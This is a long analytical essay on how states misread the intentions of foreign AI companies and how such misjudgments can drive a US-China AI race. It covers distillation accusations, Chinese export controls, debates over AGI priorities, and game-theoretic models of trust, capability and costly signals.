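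*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that US agencies accused MiniMax of collecting the step-by-step reasoning of American models, and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies also challenged DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million, which they said left out the cost of data from distillation.

The agencies made a much more limited claim about Beijing's role, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies' position was that China's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. Others have described a larger role for the state. At a House hearing in April, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute described China's "illicit campaign to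 acquire American AI capabilities". The House committees wrote in November that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". Someone who read only the House report could easily think that investigators had traced the practice to the Chinese government.

The agencies say that distillation greatly shortens development and reduces the cost of training a leading model, which would give any company a commercial motive to use it. A company acting only for profit would also have had to hide what it was doing, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China and forbid customers to use them to build competing ones. The secrecy therefore isn't a sign of state direction.

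The number of companies is mild evidence against central direction. Six rivals apparently each paid to extract similar abilities from the same few American models. A government running the campaign would probably have tried to avoid this waste by collecting the data once and sharing it. Evidence of sharing would make state direction more likely, especially if data one company had collected turned up at a rival or a military laboratory. Proof that a state agency ran the transfer stations would also point to state direction, as would proof that companies spent heavily on extracting military skills that no ordinary customer would buy.

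In talks with American officials in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). The American agencies partly agree, since they call it "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research". CyberScoop adds that AI companies and open-source groups often distill other models for legitimate purposes, and that American developers themselves face lawsuits for training on copyrighted material.

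Distillation may be a standard technique, but the agencies also object to fraudulent accounts, proxies and breaches of contract, and a company can use distillation without any of these. The defense is also weak evidence that the government directed the companies, because a government would probably defend its leading companies even if it merely wanted them to succeed.

People also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the commercial explanation for open release becomes a little stronger, because a company that acquired some of its model's abilities cheaply loses less by giving the model away.

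### What limits on exports would mean

Beijing's new interest in restricting exports is a useful test of inferring state intent from company behavior, because officials and companies may now want different things. Potkin reported in July 2026 on possible limits to foreign access but left open what form they would take. Shen (2026) reported the same month in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought a regulatory change might be close.

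On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

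The House committees treat the reported limits as part of the dependence strategy, in which Beijing first makes foreigners rely on Chinese models and then controls the supply. The draft fits that plan poorly. It leaves out access through a programming interface, where Beijing would have the most power over foreign customers because they lose the model as soon as the supplier cuts them off. A company that has already downloaded the weights can keep running them whatever Beijing decides. Officials could still withhold future models, but announcing controls early gives customers time to find other suppliers.

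Under the commercial explanation, companies would keep releasing models until an enforced rule stopped them, and would ask for exemptions in the meantime. The lighter treatment of open-source exports is consistent with this, though nobody outside the ministry knows whether companies lobbied for it. Beijing would have less reason to write general controls if it already directed each company's decisions about foreign customers. It might still want them for smaller companies that officials don't watch closely, or as a reply to American export controls.

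Security worries may explain the timing better than a plan for dependence. In August, Webster thought that Beijing could eventually restrict open models because of their hacking ability, which attackers might use against Chinese targets. He doubted that it would restrict them for fear of dissidents, since the authorities already watch China's internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. The draft controls came a month after the September report on the hacking skills of Zhipu's newest model. This fits Webster's account, but officials had been discussing limits since the summer, so the report can't have started the process.

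How officials apply the controls will reveal more than the draft does. If they refuse licenses for models with dangerous skills regardless of where the customer is, that will suggest concern about misuse. If they approve the same model for friendly countries and refuse it to countries in a dispute with Beijing, the case for a coercive purpose will be much stronger. Xiao argues in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025) that states often use economic pressure when their leverage is about to disappear, not when it is greatest. If that is right, and Beijing does want to exploit dependence on its models, it will most likely do so when good American open models begin to replace them.

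### Whether China's leaders want AGI

These disputes reflect a larger disagreement about what China's leaders want from AI. Some analysts think the leaders' main goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Others think the leaders mainly want factories, hospitals and government offices to use the AI that already exists. Analysts can interpret the same open model or subsidy quite differently depending on which goal they assume.

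Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told the House's China committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful tool, not to achieve AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' decision to compete in other ways both to Beijing's priorities and to limits on their industry. If so, their emphasis on cheap, useful models doesn't purely reflect what the state wants, since chip shortages would push them the same way.

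The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues the opposite, describing AGI as a top-priority project in the Party's technology planning. It first cites a 2018 Politburo session at which Xi treated AI breakthroughs as a source of national power. From 2020, Beijing's city government and other local governments included AGI in their plans. Beijing's government and the science ministry also backed BIGAI, a general AI research institute there. In August 2025, the State Council published its "AI+" plan, which Jamestown says wrote AGI-linked targets into national policy.

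This evidence shows that parts of the Chinese state have supported AGI research for years, but it is less convincing about the state's priorities. The best-known targets in the AI+ plan are for the use of AI, with smart devices, AI agents and similar products meant to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Local plans are also weak evidence of what national leaders want, because local officials compete for investment and adopt fashionable terms.

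Translation makes the disagreement harder to settle. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI in the Silicon Valley sense or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can do many tasks. The Politburo could have meant either when it called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. Analysts who count uses of the phrase need to check each document for what people are supposed to build.

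Companies' ambitions can also mislead observers about a government's intent. Alibaba's chief executive has said that AGI is now the company's primary objective. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites this statement as a sign that established companies are aiming for superintelligence. The statement is good evidence of Alibaba's aims but weak evidence of the government's, since the goal of AGI also attracts investors and researchers. In January 2025, the Chinese army's newspaper gave a full page to an essay on AGI and war by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng (available in English in *PLA Daily translation*, 2026). Such military interest is also weak evidence of the government's intent, because armies study many technologies that their governments have not decided to build.

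The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that China's government is in the race to superintelligence that many Americans describe. His criticism is useful because American companies can cite such a race to argue for money and lighter regulation. But their interest in the idea doesn't make it false, and a secret Chinese program might leave little public evidence.

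The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) puts less weight on Beijing's aims. It describes several strong Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year, including Zhipu's GLM-5, which works with Huawei chips and scored just behind GPT-5.2. The Washington Times (2026) quotes its distinction between risks from the Chinese state's own use of AI and risks from the spread of Chinese models through open release and low prices. The second kind of risk exists whatever China's leaders want. The distinction is a sensible basis for security precautions, but it can't show whether Beijing is trying to reach AGI first.

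The two views predict different uses of scarce resources. Leaders who put AGI first would probably concentrate the best chips in one or two laboratories and stop them from publishing their strongest models. Leaders who put wide use first would spread chips and money across many industries and welcome free models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best labs would be free to publish their leading models 30% of the time under the first policy and 80% under the second. An analyst who thought the two policies equally likely would lower the probability of an AGI-first policy from 50% to 27% after seeing such releases. Repeating this update for each of ten releases would overstate the evidence if they all happened under one unchanged policy.

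The public record better supports the view that Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used. Its leaders may still want AGI eventually, or decide to put it first once they have more chips, and Jamestown's evidence is a good reason to keep checking.

### AlphaGo as American power

Chinese analysts face the same problem when they look at American companies. In March 2016, a program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent, developed the program. The following year, AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then the world champion, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. According to an article in the online publication Lawfare, the event's official theme was exploring the mysteries of Go, but people saw it as a battle between man and machine.

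Xiao collected more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to find out whether AlphaGo had changed what the army's researchers wrote about. Because they might have written more about AI after 2016 anyway, Xiao used the synthetic control method, which combines unaffected data series into an artificial comparison that closely follows the real series before an event. If the real series then rises well above the comparison, the event is a likely cause. Publications on military AI rose significantly after AlphaGo, which Xiao calls a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

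The method can't rule out another cause that affected only AI at the same time. In 2014, the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology, and it was explaining the plan in more detail around the time of the match. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, quotes Wang Li of a state-owned defense electronics group, who cited the strategy as a reason for China to catch up. Chinese researchers were therefore responding to American government statements as well as to a company's technology.

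Xiao also read what the researchers wrote about DeepMind. They regularly connected its abilities with American power and "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities" (quoted in Patell and Guest, 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*). This was partly reasonable, because if an American-owned company can build such a system, the American military may be able to buy or copy something similar, even if the company has no interest in war.

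DeepMind was a British company, and its founders had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling it to Google in 2014, so it would have been a mistake to conclude that it was working for the Pentagon. Xiao's findings show that Chinese researchers used DeepMind to estimate American capability, much as Americans treat a new DeepSeek model as a measure of China's progress. The findings do not show that the researchers believed DeepMind took orders from Washington.

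### Starlink and the better case for suspicion

Chinese analysts have stronger grounds for treating Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, as part of American power. Ukraine's army has relied on it since Russia invaded in 2022, the Pentagon has paid for some of that service, and SpaceX sells the US government a military version called Starshield.

In a 2022 article in the Chinese journal *Modern Defence Technology*, the military researcher Ren Yuanzhen and colleagues argued that China should be able to track Starlink satellites and, if they threatened national security, disable or destroy them. The researchers worried that the network could give American drones and fighter aircraft much faster communications. Their concern was what the American military could do with Starlink, which does not depend on whether Washington ordered SpaceX to build it.

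In December 2021, China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites. It had a legal basis for treating these encounters as a matter for the American government, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. But a government can be legally responsible for a company's satellites without having directed their movements.

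In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, even though the United States was arming Ukraine. An analyst who saw SpaceX purely as an arm of the American state would have had trouble predicting that. Starlink could still threaten China, because SpaceX might behave differently in a war involving American forces.

### Pentagon contracts and other American links

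AI companies have since moved closer to the American military. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Patell and Guest cite these awards as evidence that the government wants to buy advanced AI for military use. They also warn that rivals might overestimate how close American companies are to their government.

A Chinese analyst who used the indicators that Americans apply to Chinese companies would find plenty to report.

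| Link that Americans look for in China | American example |
|---|---|
| Military contracts | The Pentagon's 2025 awards to four AI developers |
| Executives with official posts | The US Army made senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir reserve officers in June 2025 |
| Former security officials in the company | Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 |
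| State shareholding | The US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 |
| Legal duty to help intelligence agencies | A surveillance law, Section 702, lets the government compel communications companies to assist it |

These facts would justify believing that the American military can get advanced AI from private companies, but not that Washington decides which models OpenAI releases or what Google charges. The links also differ in some ways from the Chinese ones. American companies can challenge the government in independent courts and criticize it in public, which makes it harder for officials to turn a legal power or a shareholding into control. A fair analyst would therefore give the same kind of link less weight in the United States, but would not ignore it.

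### When American AI companies refused

Open conflict with the government is much better evidence of independence. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, and the company decided not to renew its contract. It then promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. The 2018 decision was an accurate guide to Google's position for several years but is now out of date.

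In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. By refusing, Anthropic risked a valuable contract and much other government business, which a company under the state's direction would have been very unlikely to do.

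The dispute is weaker evidence that the American military faces limits on its use of AI. OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the Pentagon, so Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the government of advanced models. The punishment of Anthropic also showed how much pressure officials would put on a company that resisted. A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was independent and that the US government wanted American AI companies to be less independent.

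In March 2026, a Chinese defense ministry spokesman warned that the unrestricted use of American military AI could lead to a future like the one in *The Terminator*. He was criticizing the American government, and his warning does not show whether Beijing had changed its view of the companies. Xiao's method could help researchers find out. They could compare how Chinese military journals described Anthropic and its competitors before and after February 2026, and check whether their writers began to treat the companies' aims as separate from Washington's.

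Americans are unlikely to find many similar disputes in China, because a Chinese company that objected to a military request would probably do so privately. The absence of public refusals is therefore only weak evidence that Chinese companies are willing to do whatever the army asks.

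## How misjudged intent drives an AI race

A wrong guess about a foreign company does little harm until a government acts on it. Governments act on such guesses by restricting exports, funding competitors or hurrying their own AI programs, and the other state then has to guess what those acts mean. This can start a race in which each state develops AI faster and less carefully than it would if it trusted the other to hold back.

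### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) described how even peaceful states can become trapped because many of the things they do to protect themselves make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could raid Germany's coast and cut off its trade and colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany began building a powerful navy of its own, Britain objected that it could only be for attack. Jervis thought the British were partly right, because Germany did intend to use its navy against Britain, but that they overlooked how threatening the British navy was to Germany.

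Governments make the dilemma worse when they assume that rivals know their own intentions are peaceful. They then take a rival's objection to their weapons as a sign of guilt. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". American officials could make a similar mistake over AI chips. They said in 2022 that new export controls were meant to slow China's military, not its economy. If they assume that Beijing believes this, they will see hostility in Chinese retaliation that Chinese officials regard as self-defense.

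Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defense and whether outsiders can tell an attacking force from a defending one. If they can, peaceful states can recognize one another. Governments therefore watch for actions a peaceful state would have no reason to take, such as building a railway with no commercial value near a border. Analysts use the same reasoning when they look for companies acting against their own interest. With AI they will find fewer such actions, because almost every chip, data center and model has some commercial value.

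### Why a country's economy matters as well as its technology

Distinguishability is how easily an outside state can tell civilian from military use of a technology. Researchers have mostly treated it as a property of the technology itself, and AI's distinguishability is low because the same chips, data and algorithms serve both uses. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kot (2025) argues that this property can't fully explain why one state worries about another's progress. Taiwan has long dominated the production of advanced chips, yet the United States worries much more about China's progress.

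Kot adds two features of a country's political economy: how far private companies are subordinate to the state, and how closely civilian and military industries work together. Where both ties are strong, a foreign seller can't be confident that a chip sold to a carmaker will stay with the carmaker. Two countries with identical technology could therefore alarm their neighbors to different degrees.

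### From named buyers to a whole country

Kot tests the idea on American export controls, which changed as American officials' view of China's economy changed.

| Period | How American officials saw China's economy | American controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | All trade would help the army | Near-total embargo |
| 1990s and 2000s | Civilian and military buyers were fairly easy to separate | Easier sales to civilians, tighter limits on the military |
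| Since the mid-2010s | The two were increasingly hard to separate | Many more named companies, then limits on the whole country |

The 1980s are an exception to the pattern. The United States was then helping to strengthen China's army against the Soviet Union, so it had little reason to care whether the Chinese military acquired a technology.

In the 1990s American export policy came to depend on whether the buyer was civilian or military. Under a 1996 rule, an American company could sell a Chinese civilian buyer a computer of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a license, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000. Such sales were still easy in 2020. Kot cites an estimate that $22.6 billion of American exports to China that year involved controlled dual-use technology, and that about 98% of it went without a license.

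Washington used the Entity List to target particular buyers that worried it. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese entries that Kot attributes to military use in China rose from 132 to 712, an increase that accounted for 66% of all new Chinese entries. But because the list names companies one at a time, a listed company can set up a new firm under another name and keep buying.

The chip controls of October 2022 applied to all of China and covered ordinary commercial products. Officials could support such a rule without thinking that most Chinese buyers work for the military. Suppose one buyer in 20 would pass its chips to the military and nobody can tell which one. Blocking all 20 makes sense if that one diversion would do more than 19 times the harm of blocking one civilian sale. But the other 19 buyers still lose their supply, and Beijing sees a restriction on the whole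 country.

### What a single case can prove

Kot acknowledges a weakness in his argument. Officials who already see a country as an enemy are likely both to restrict its trade and to regard its companies as part of its army, so fear of China could explain both. The comparison with Taiwan has the same problem, because Taiwan has a friendly government as well as a different economy. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need to compare two periods when hostility was equal but China's companies were easier to distinguish from the state in one than in the other. Kot doubts that such periods exist.

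The Entity List numbers are also awkward evidence, because the listings Kot uses to show that American officials saw more companies as linked to the army are themselves the restrictions he is trying to explain. Officials had other motives too. When they listed Huawei in 2019, they mainly cited violations of sanctions on Iran, and the listing also put pressure on China in trade talks. In July 2025, Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 AI chip to China, three months after stopping them. China's economy can't have changed much in that time, so bargaining or lobbying is a better explanation.

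Kot did not study how China sees the United States, though he cites research suggesting that American civilian and military technology are even more closely linked than China's. His case explains well why American controls spread from named buyers to a whole country. It is weaker evidence about why Washington wanted to restrict China in the first place, and it can't show that other rivals behave the same way.

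### How foreign backlash can deepen the ties

China's leaders may have tightened their hold on companies mainly because they felt insecure, as Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue in *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash*. They point to the 2008 financial crisis, protests in Tibet and Xinjiang, and Edward Snowden's revelation that American intelligence had broken into Huawei's servers. The Communist Party responded with security laws, more party branches and more state investment in private companies. Foreign governments saw these measures as giving Beijing new ways to use companies against them.

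American treatment of Chinese investors changed quickly. In 2015, CFIUS approved the sale of two American chip designers, Integrated Silicon Solution and OmniVision, to Chinese investor groups. At the end of 2016, President Obama blocked a Chinese purchase of the American business of Aixtron, a German maker of chip machinery, and the Treasury cited the buyer's links to the Chinese government. By 2018, Senator John Cornyn argued that there was "no real difference" in risk between a state-owned Chinese company and a private one.

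The backlash may in turn have brought Chinese companies closer to the state. Xi responded to restrictions on foreign technology by saying that self-reliance "is not a bad thing". A Chinese chip company that can't buy what it needs abroad has to find suppliers and funding at home, and much of that funding comes from the state. An American analyst who later examines the company will find more state ties than before and may recommend further restrictions, even though the earlier ones helped create those ties.

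Pearson and her coauthors have good evidence that the Party's expansion alarmed foreign governments, but weaker evidence that this alarm made the Party expand further. Party committees had already spread to most nonstate companies by 2017, before Congress widened its investment reviews or Washington cut Huawei off from American chips. Those measures can't have caused that spread, though they may have affected what companies did later. Researchers could test for a later effect by comparing Chinese companies that lost access to foreign technology with similar ones that kept it, to see which took more state money afterward.

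### A trust game

A simple game can show how a small mistake about intent starts a race. The political scientist Andrew Kydd uses games like this to study trust, which he treats as a belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In this game, two states choose at the same time whether to hold back on dangerous AI development or race. The numbers show how much one state values each outcome.

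| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 4 | 0 |
| The state races | 3 | 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, and the outcome they like least is holding back alone. Jervis uses the same order of preferences in his version of the Stag Hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but each is tempted to chase a rabbit if he doubts the others.

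Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good when

4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* ≥ 2/3.

Suppose the state begins 75% confident that its rival will show restraint. It expects restraint to be worth 3 and racing 2.75, so it holds back. Then it learns that a city in the rival country has subsidized an AI company. Cities there subsidize AI companies whatever the national government intends, so the news should not change the state's estimate. An analyst nevertheless treats the subsidy as twice as likely if the rival is planning to race. The estimated odds of the rival's restraint fall from 3:1 to 3:2, which is 60%. Restraint now seems worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the state races.

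The rival's plans have not changed. If it was going to hold back, it now gets the worst outcome, 0, and will probably start racing as soon as it can. Each state then gets 2 instead of the 4 each could have had. The first state may conclude that its analyst was right, because the rival is now racing.

Smaller errors can have the same effect if they accumulate. If a state sees three reports of the same subsidy and wrongly treats them as independent evidence, each 1.2 times as likely if its rival is hostile, its confidence that the rival is not hostile would fall from 75% to 63%.

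Misreading the subsidy as a 2-to-1 sign of hostility changes the decision only for states that begin between about 67% and 80% confident. A state that began at 95% would still be 90% confident and would hold back, while a state that began at 50% would have raced anyway. Misjudged intent is therefore most dangerous between rivals that trust each other just enough to cooperate.

A rival's restraint is also less certain than its good intentions, because a peaceful rival may still race out of fear. If there is a 90% chance that the rival is peaceful and an 80% chance that a peaceful rival will hold back, the chance of restraint is 72%, assuming that a hostile rival always races.

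### The cost of trusting too much

The opposite mistake, dismissing real evidence that a rival plans to race, can lead to a larger loss. Suppose the rival secretly orders its leading AI company to give its best models to the army before anyone else. A careful analyst would consider this order nine times as likely from a rival planning to race as from one planning restraint, which would lower the chance of restraint from 75% to 25%. If the analyst instead dismisses the order as ordinary business, the state holds back when it should race. With a 25% chance of restraint, the expected result is 1 from holding back and 2.25 from racing, so the state loses 1.25.

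By the same measure, the loss from the false alarm over the subsidy was only 0.25, or 1 if the rival was certain to respond by racing too. Missing the threat is worse here partly because the evidence was much stronger. If the analyst had overlooked a genuine 2-to-1 sign of hostility, the loss would have been only 0.2.

The confidence a state needs also depends on how badly it would suffer if it held back alone. If falling behind in AI meant permanent domination by the rival, with a payoff of −10 instead of 0, the state would need to be more than 92% sure that its rival would hold back too. Few governments trust each other that much. Claims that the winner of an AI race will rule the world can therefore make restraint harder even if nobody's view of the rival's intentions changes.

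Jervis warned that people who understand the security dilemma may be especially likely to miss a real threat. British leaders in the 1930s tended to treat Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views on what had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited an insecure Germany that wanted to keep the peace. An analyst who has seen many false alarms about Chinese companies could make the same mistake with a company that is working under government orders.

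### When states misjudge capability

States can also race because they don't know how strong their rivals are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a mathematical model of two states developing a dangerous technology. Each state starts with a certain capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety:

*performance* = *capability* − *safety*

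Safety is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the winner can use the technology without a disaster. A state that cuts safety from 0.9 to 0.5 performs better, but if it wins, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that harms both states equally. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus enmity if its rival wins safely. Enmity measures how much a state minds losing.

The state with the better performance is more likely to win, but how much more likely depends on the decisiveness of the race, *m*:

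*probability of winning* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m* × *lead*))

With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 5 and a 99% chance if *m* is 50. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a state gains more from each bit of safety it gives up.

The researchers then compared three information conditions. If neither state knows even its own capability, both make the same choice and generally take fewer risks. If each knows only its own, weaker states cut safety more than stronger ones. If each knows both capabilities, the danger depends on the gap between them.

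In a race with full information where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of 50%. If the gap is only 0.09, safety falls to 10% and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If the gap is at least 0.9, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

Revealing capabilities can therefore reduce risk if it shows two states that they are far apart, or increase risk if it shows them that they are close. In the researchers' main example, full information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when *m* is higher. When luck plays a large part, even close rivals have little reason to give up safety for a slightly better chance of winning.

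Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with history. The launch of Sputnik publicly showed Soviet strength, and the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own program. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not provoke a race. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they are not a test of the model. Another of their examples, the missile race of the late 1950s, fits less well. The United States wrongly thought it was behind and responded by building many more missiles, which is not the same as making each one less safe.

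AI is partly a public race, and the best released Chinese and American systems are close in ability. If the race is also decisive, it has the combination of features that is dangerous in the model. But companies have stronger systems that they haven't released, so governments may misjudge the gap between the two countries.

The model assumes that both states know how much enmity there is, so it leaves out uncertainty about intent. One could model misjudged intent by having both states overestimate how much a rival's victory would hurt them. In a fully decisive race with a capability gap of 0.3, true enmity of 0.4 would give a safety level of 75%. If both states wrongly believed that enmity was 0.9, because each thought the other's companies were building weapons, safety would fall to 33%. The researchers did not test this case, but it suggests that misreading companies could make a race more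 dangerous even if everyone knew exactly how good the technology was.

### Two arguments from 2026

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when it would be in a state's own interest to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. In their model, each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. They based the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely, so it is best treated as an assumption.

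The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and, most importantly, the harm from losing control of it. A state that was certain to win by racing would have an 85% chance of a safe victory and a 15% chance of catastrophe. If catastrophe was nearly six times as bad as a safe victory was good, it would gain nothing on average by racing.

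The model has four possible situations, called worlds. In Safe Harmony, catastrophe would be so harmful that both states pause whatever they think of each other. In Preemption, both race because they fear the rival's victory more than a catastrophe, and this is most likely when they are nearly equal. In Subversion, the leader pauses but the weaker state takes the chance to catch up. In the Trust world, each state would pause if it were confident that the other would too, as in the trust game. Correcting a mistake about intent could stop a race in the Trust world, but not in Preemption.

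In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a verbal argument that addresses China's intentions more directly. They argue that by racing, the United States risks losing to a rival, starting a war, or losing control of AI. In their judgment, China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", so an American rush could provoke China into racing. Their policy advice depends heavily on that judgment. If China were already racing in secret, American restraint might leave the United States behind, although the danger of losing control would remain.

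Each of these works concerns a different kind of uncertainty.

| Work | What states are unsure about |
|---|---|
| Trust game | Intent: whether the rival would return restraint |
| Kot | Intent and use: whether civilian technology will reach the army |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capability: how strong each state is |
| Roussel and colleagues | Technology: whether superintelligence is possible, and, in the Trust world, what the rival will do |
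| Rendall and colleagues | Both capability and intent, without a formal model |

Evidence that reduces one kind of uncertainty may not reduce another. A government could learn exactly how good a rival's models are and still not know whether the rival would slow down if asked.

### Would there be a race anyway?

Skeptics can argue that states would race even if each knew the other's intent perfectly. The trust game assumes that both states prefer mutual restraint to leading alone. If leading alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is always better, however much a state trusts its rival, and better intelligence would only confirm that each side wants to win.

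The United States and China have real conflicts of interest, above all over Taiwan. Military-civil fusion is an announced Chinese policy, so American officials have good reason to expect some civilian technology to reach China's army. Economic rivalry alone could also drive a race. Kot points out that Western governments have clashed with China over electric cars, which have little direct military use, and that the United States and Japan competed bitterly in the 1980s although they were allies.

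Profit explains well why companies race. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete for customers even if China had no AI industry, and Alibaba and Moonshot would do the same if America had none. A government that wanted to hold back would have to restrain its own companies as well as trust its rival.

Profit explains export controls poorly, because the controls cost American companies sales. Pearson and colleagues quote the head of the American chip industry's trade group as saying that China provided about a third of the industry's revenue and that losing it would be "disastrous". They also argue that great-power rivalry can explain why the United States and China compete, but not why so much of the conflict centers on companies. Fear of what the state might do with those companies explains this better, whether or not the fear is accurate.

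We can test how much a mistake mattered by looking at what happened after people discovered it. The record gives some support to skeptics who doubt that such mistakes matter much. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. The United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead in long-range missiles, when it had 40, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

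Both mistakes were mainly about capability, and the United States had other reasons to want these weapons, so the cases can't show how much the original error contributed to either program. But they suggest that correcting an error may not stop a race that the error helped start. By the time the error is discovered, the program has money, staff and political supporters, and the rival may have begun its own.

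## Costly signals, verification and the prospects for cooperation

A government that wants to avoid an AI race, or slow one that has begun, has to convince its rival that it would hold back too. Saying so achieves little, because a government planning to race would say the same. A government can be more convincing if it does something that a state with worse intentions would be unwilling to do, or accepts limits that its rival can check. AI makes the first approach harder because companies, not governments, take most of the actions outsiders can see, and the second harder because companies and armies both want to keep secrets.

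### How a costly signal separates states

Suppose a state is considering whether to open its data centers to foreign inspectors. A restrained state would lose some commercial secrets, a loss of 2. An aggressive state would also have to give up a hidden military project, for a total loss of 6. If either would gain 4 from its rival's trust, only the restrained state will make the offer, so the rival can tell from the offer which kind of state it faces. If both stood to lose 2, both would make the offer and the rival would learn nothing, so even a large loss does not by itself make a signal informative.

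Real signals rarely separate restrained states from aggressive ones so cleanly. If 80% of restrained states and 20% of aggressive ones would make the offer, the likelihood ratio is 4. A rival that was 50% confident that the state was restrained would become 80% confident after seeing the offer.

In a 2023 report for CSET, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied four kinds of costly signal to AI.

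| Kind | When the sender pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, whatever it does later | Continuing to account for the AI chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it can earn some of the money back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

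A public promise constrains a government only if someone would notice a breach and punish it. Investment in interpretable models is an imperfect signal of restraint, because these models also help developers find faults, and a company might want them for that reason alone.

Companies can send such signals too. Anthropic held back its first Claude chatbot until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated this as an installment cost, since Anthropic could not recover what it lost by waiting.

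### When the sender is a company

Anthropic's wait was evidence about Anthropic, but hardly about the US government, which had not asked for it. Conversely, a president can promise restraint without having any legal power to make a company slow down.

Rivals can easily confuse a company with its government, as Chinese military researchers did when they treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks an American company is 50% likely to delay a model if Washington wants restraint and 40% likely if Washington wants to race. If the analyst initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington wants restraint, a delay should raise that estimate to only 56%. An analyst who assumes that the company speaks for the state will raise it much further, and may feel deceived when another American company speeds up.

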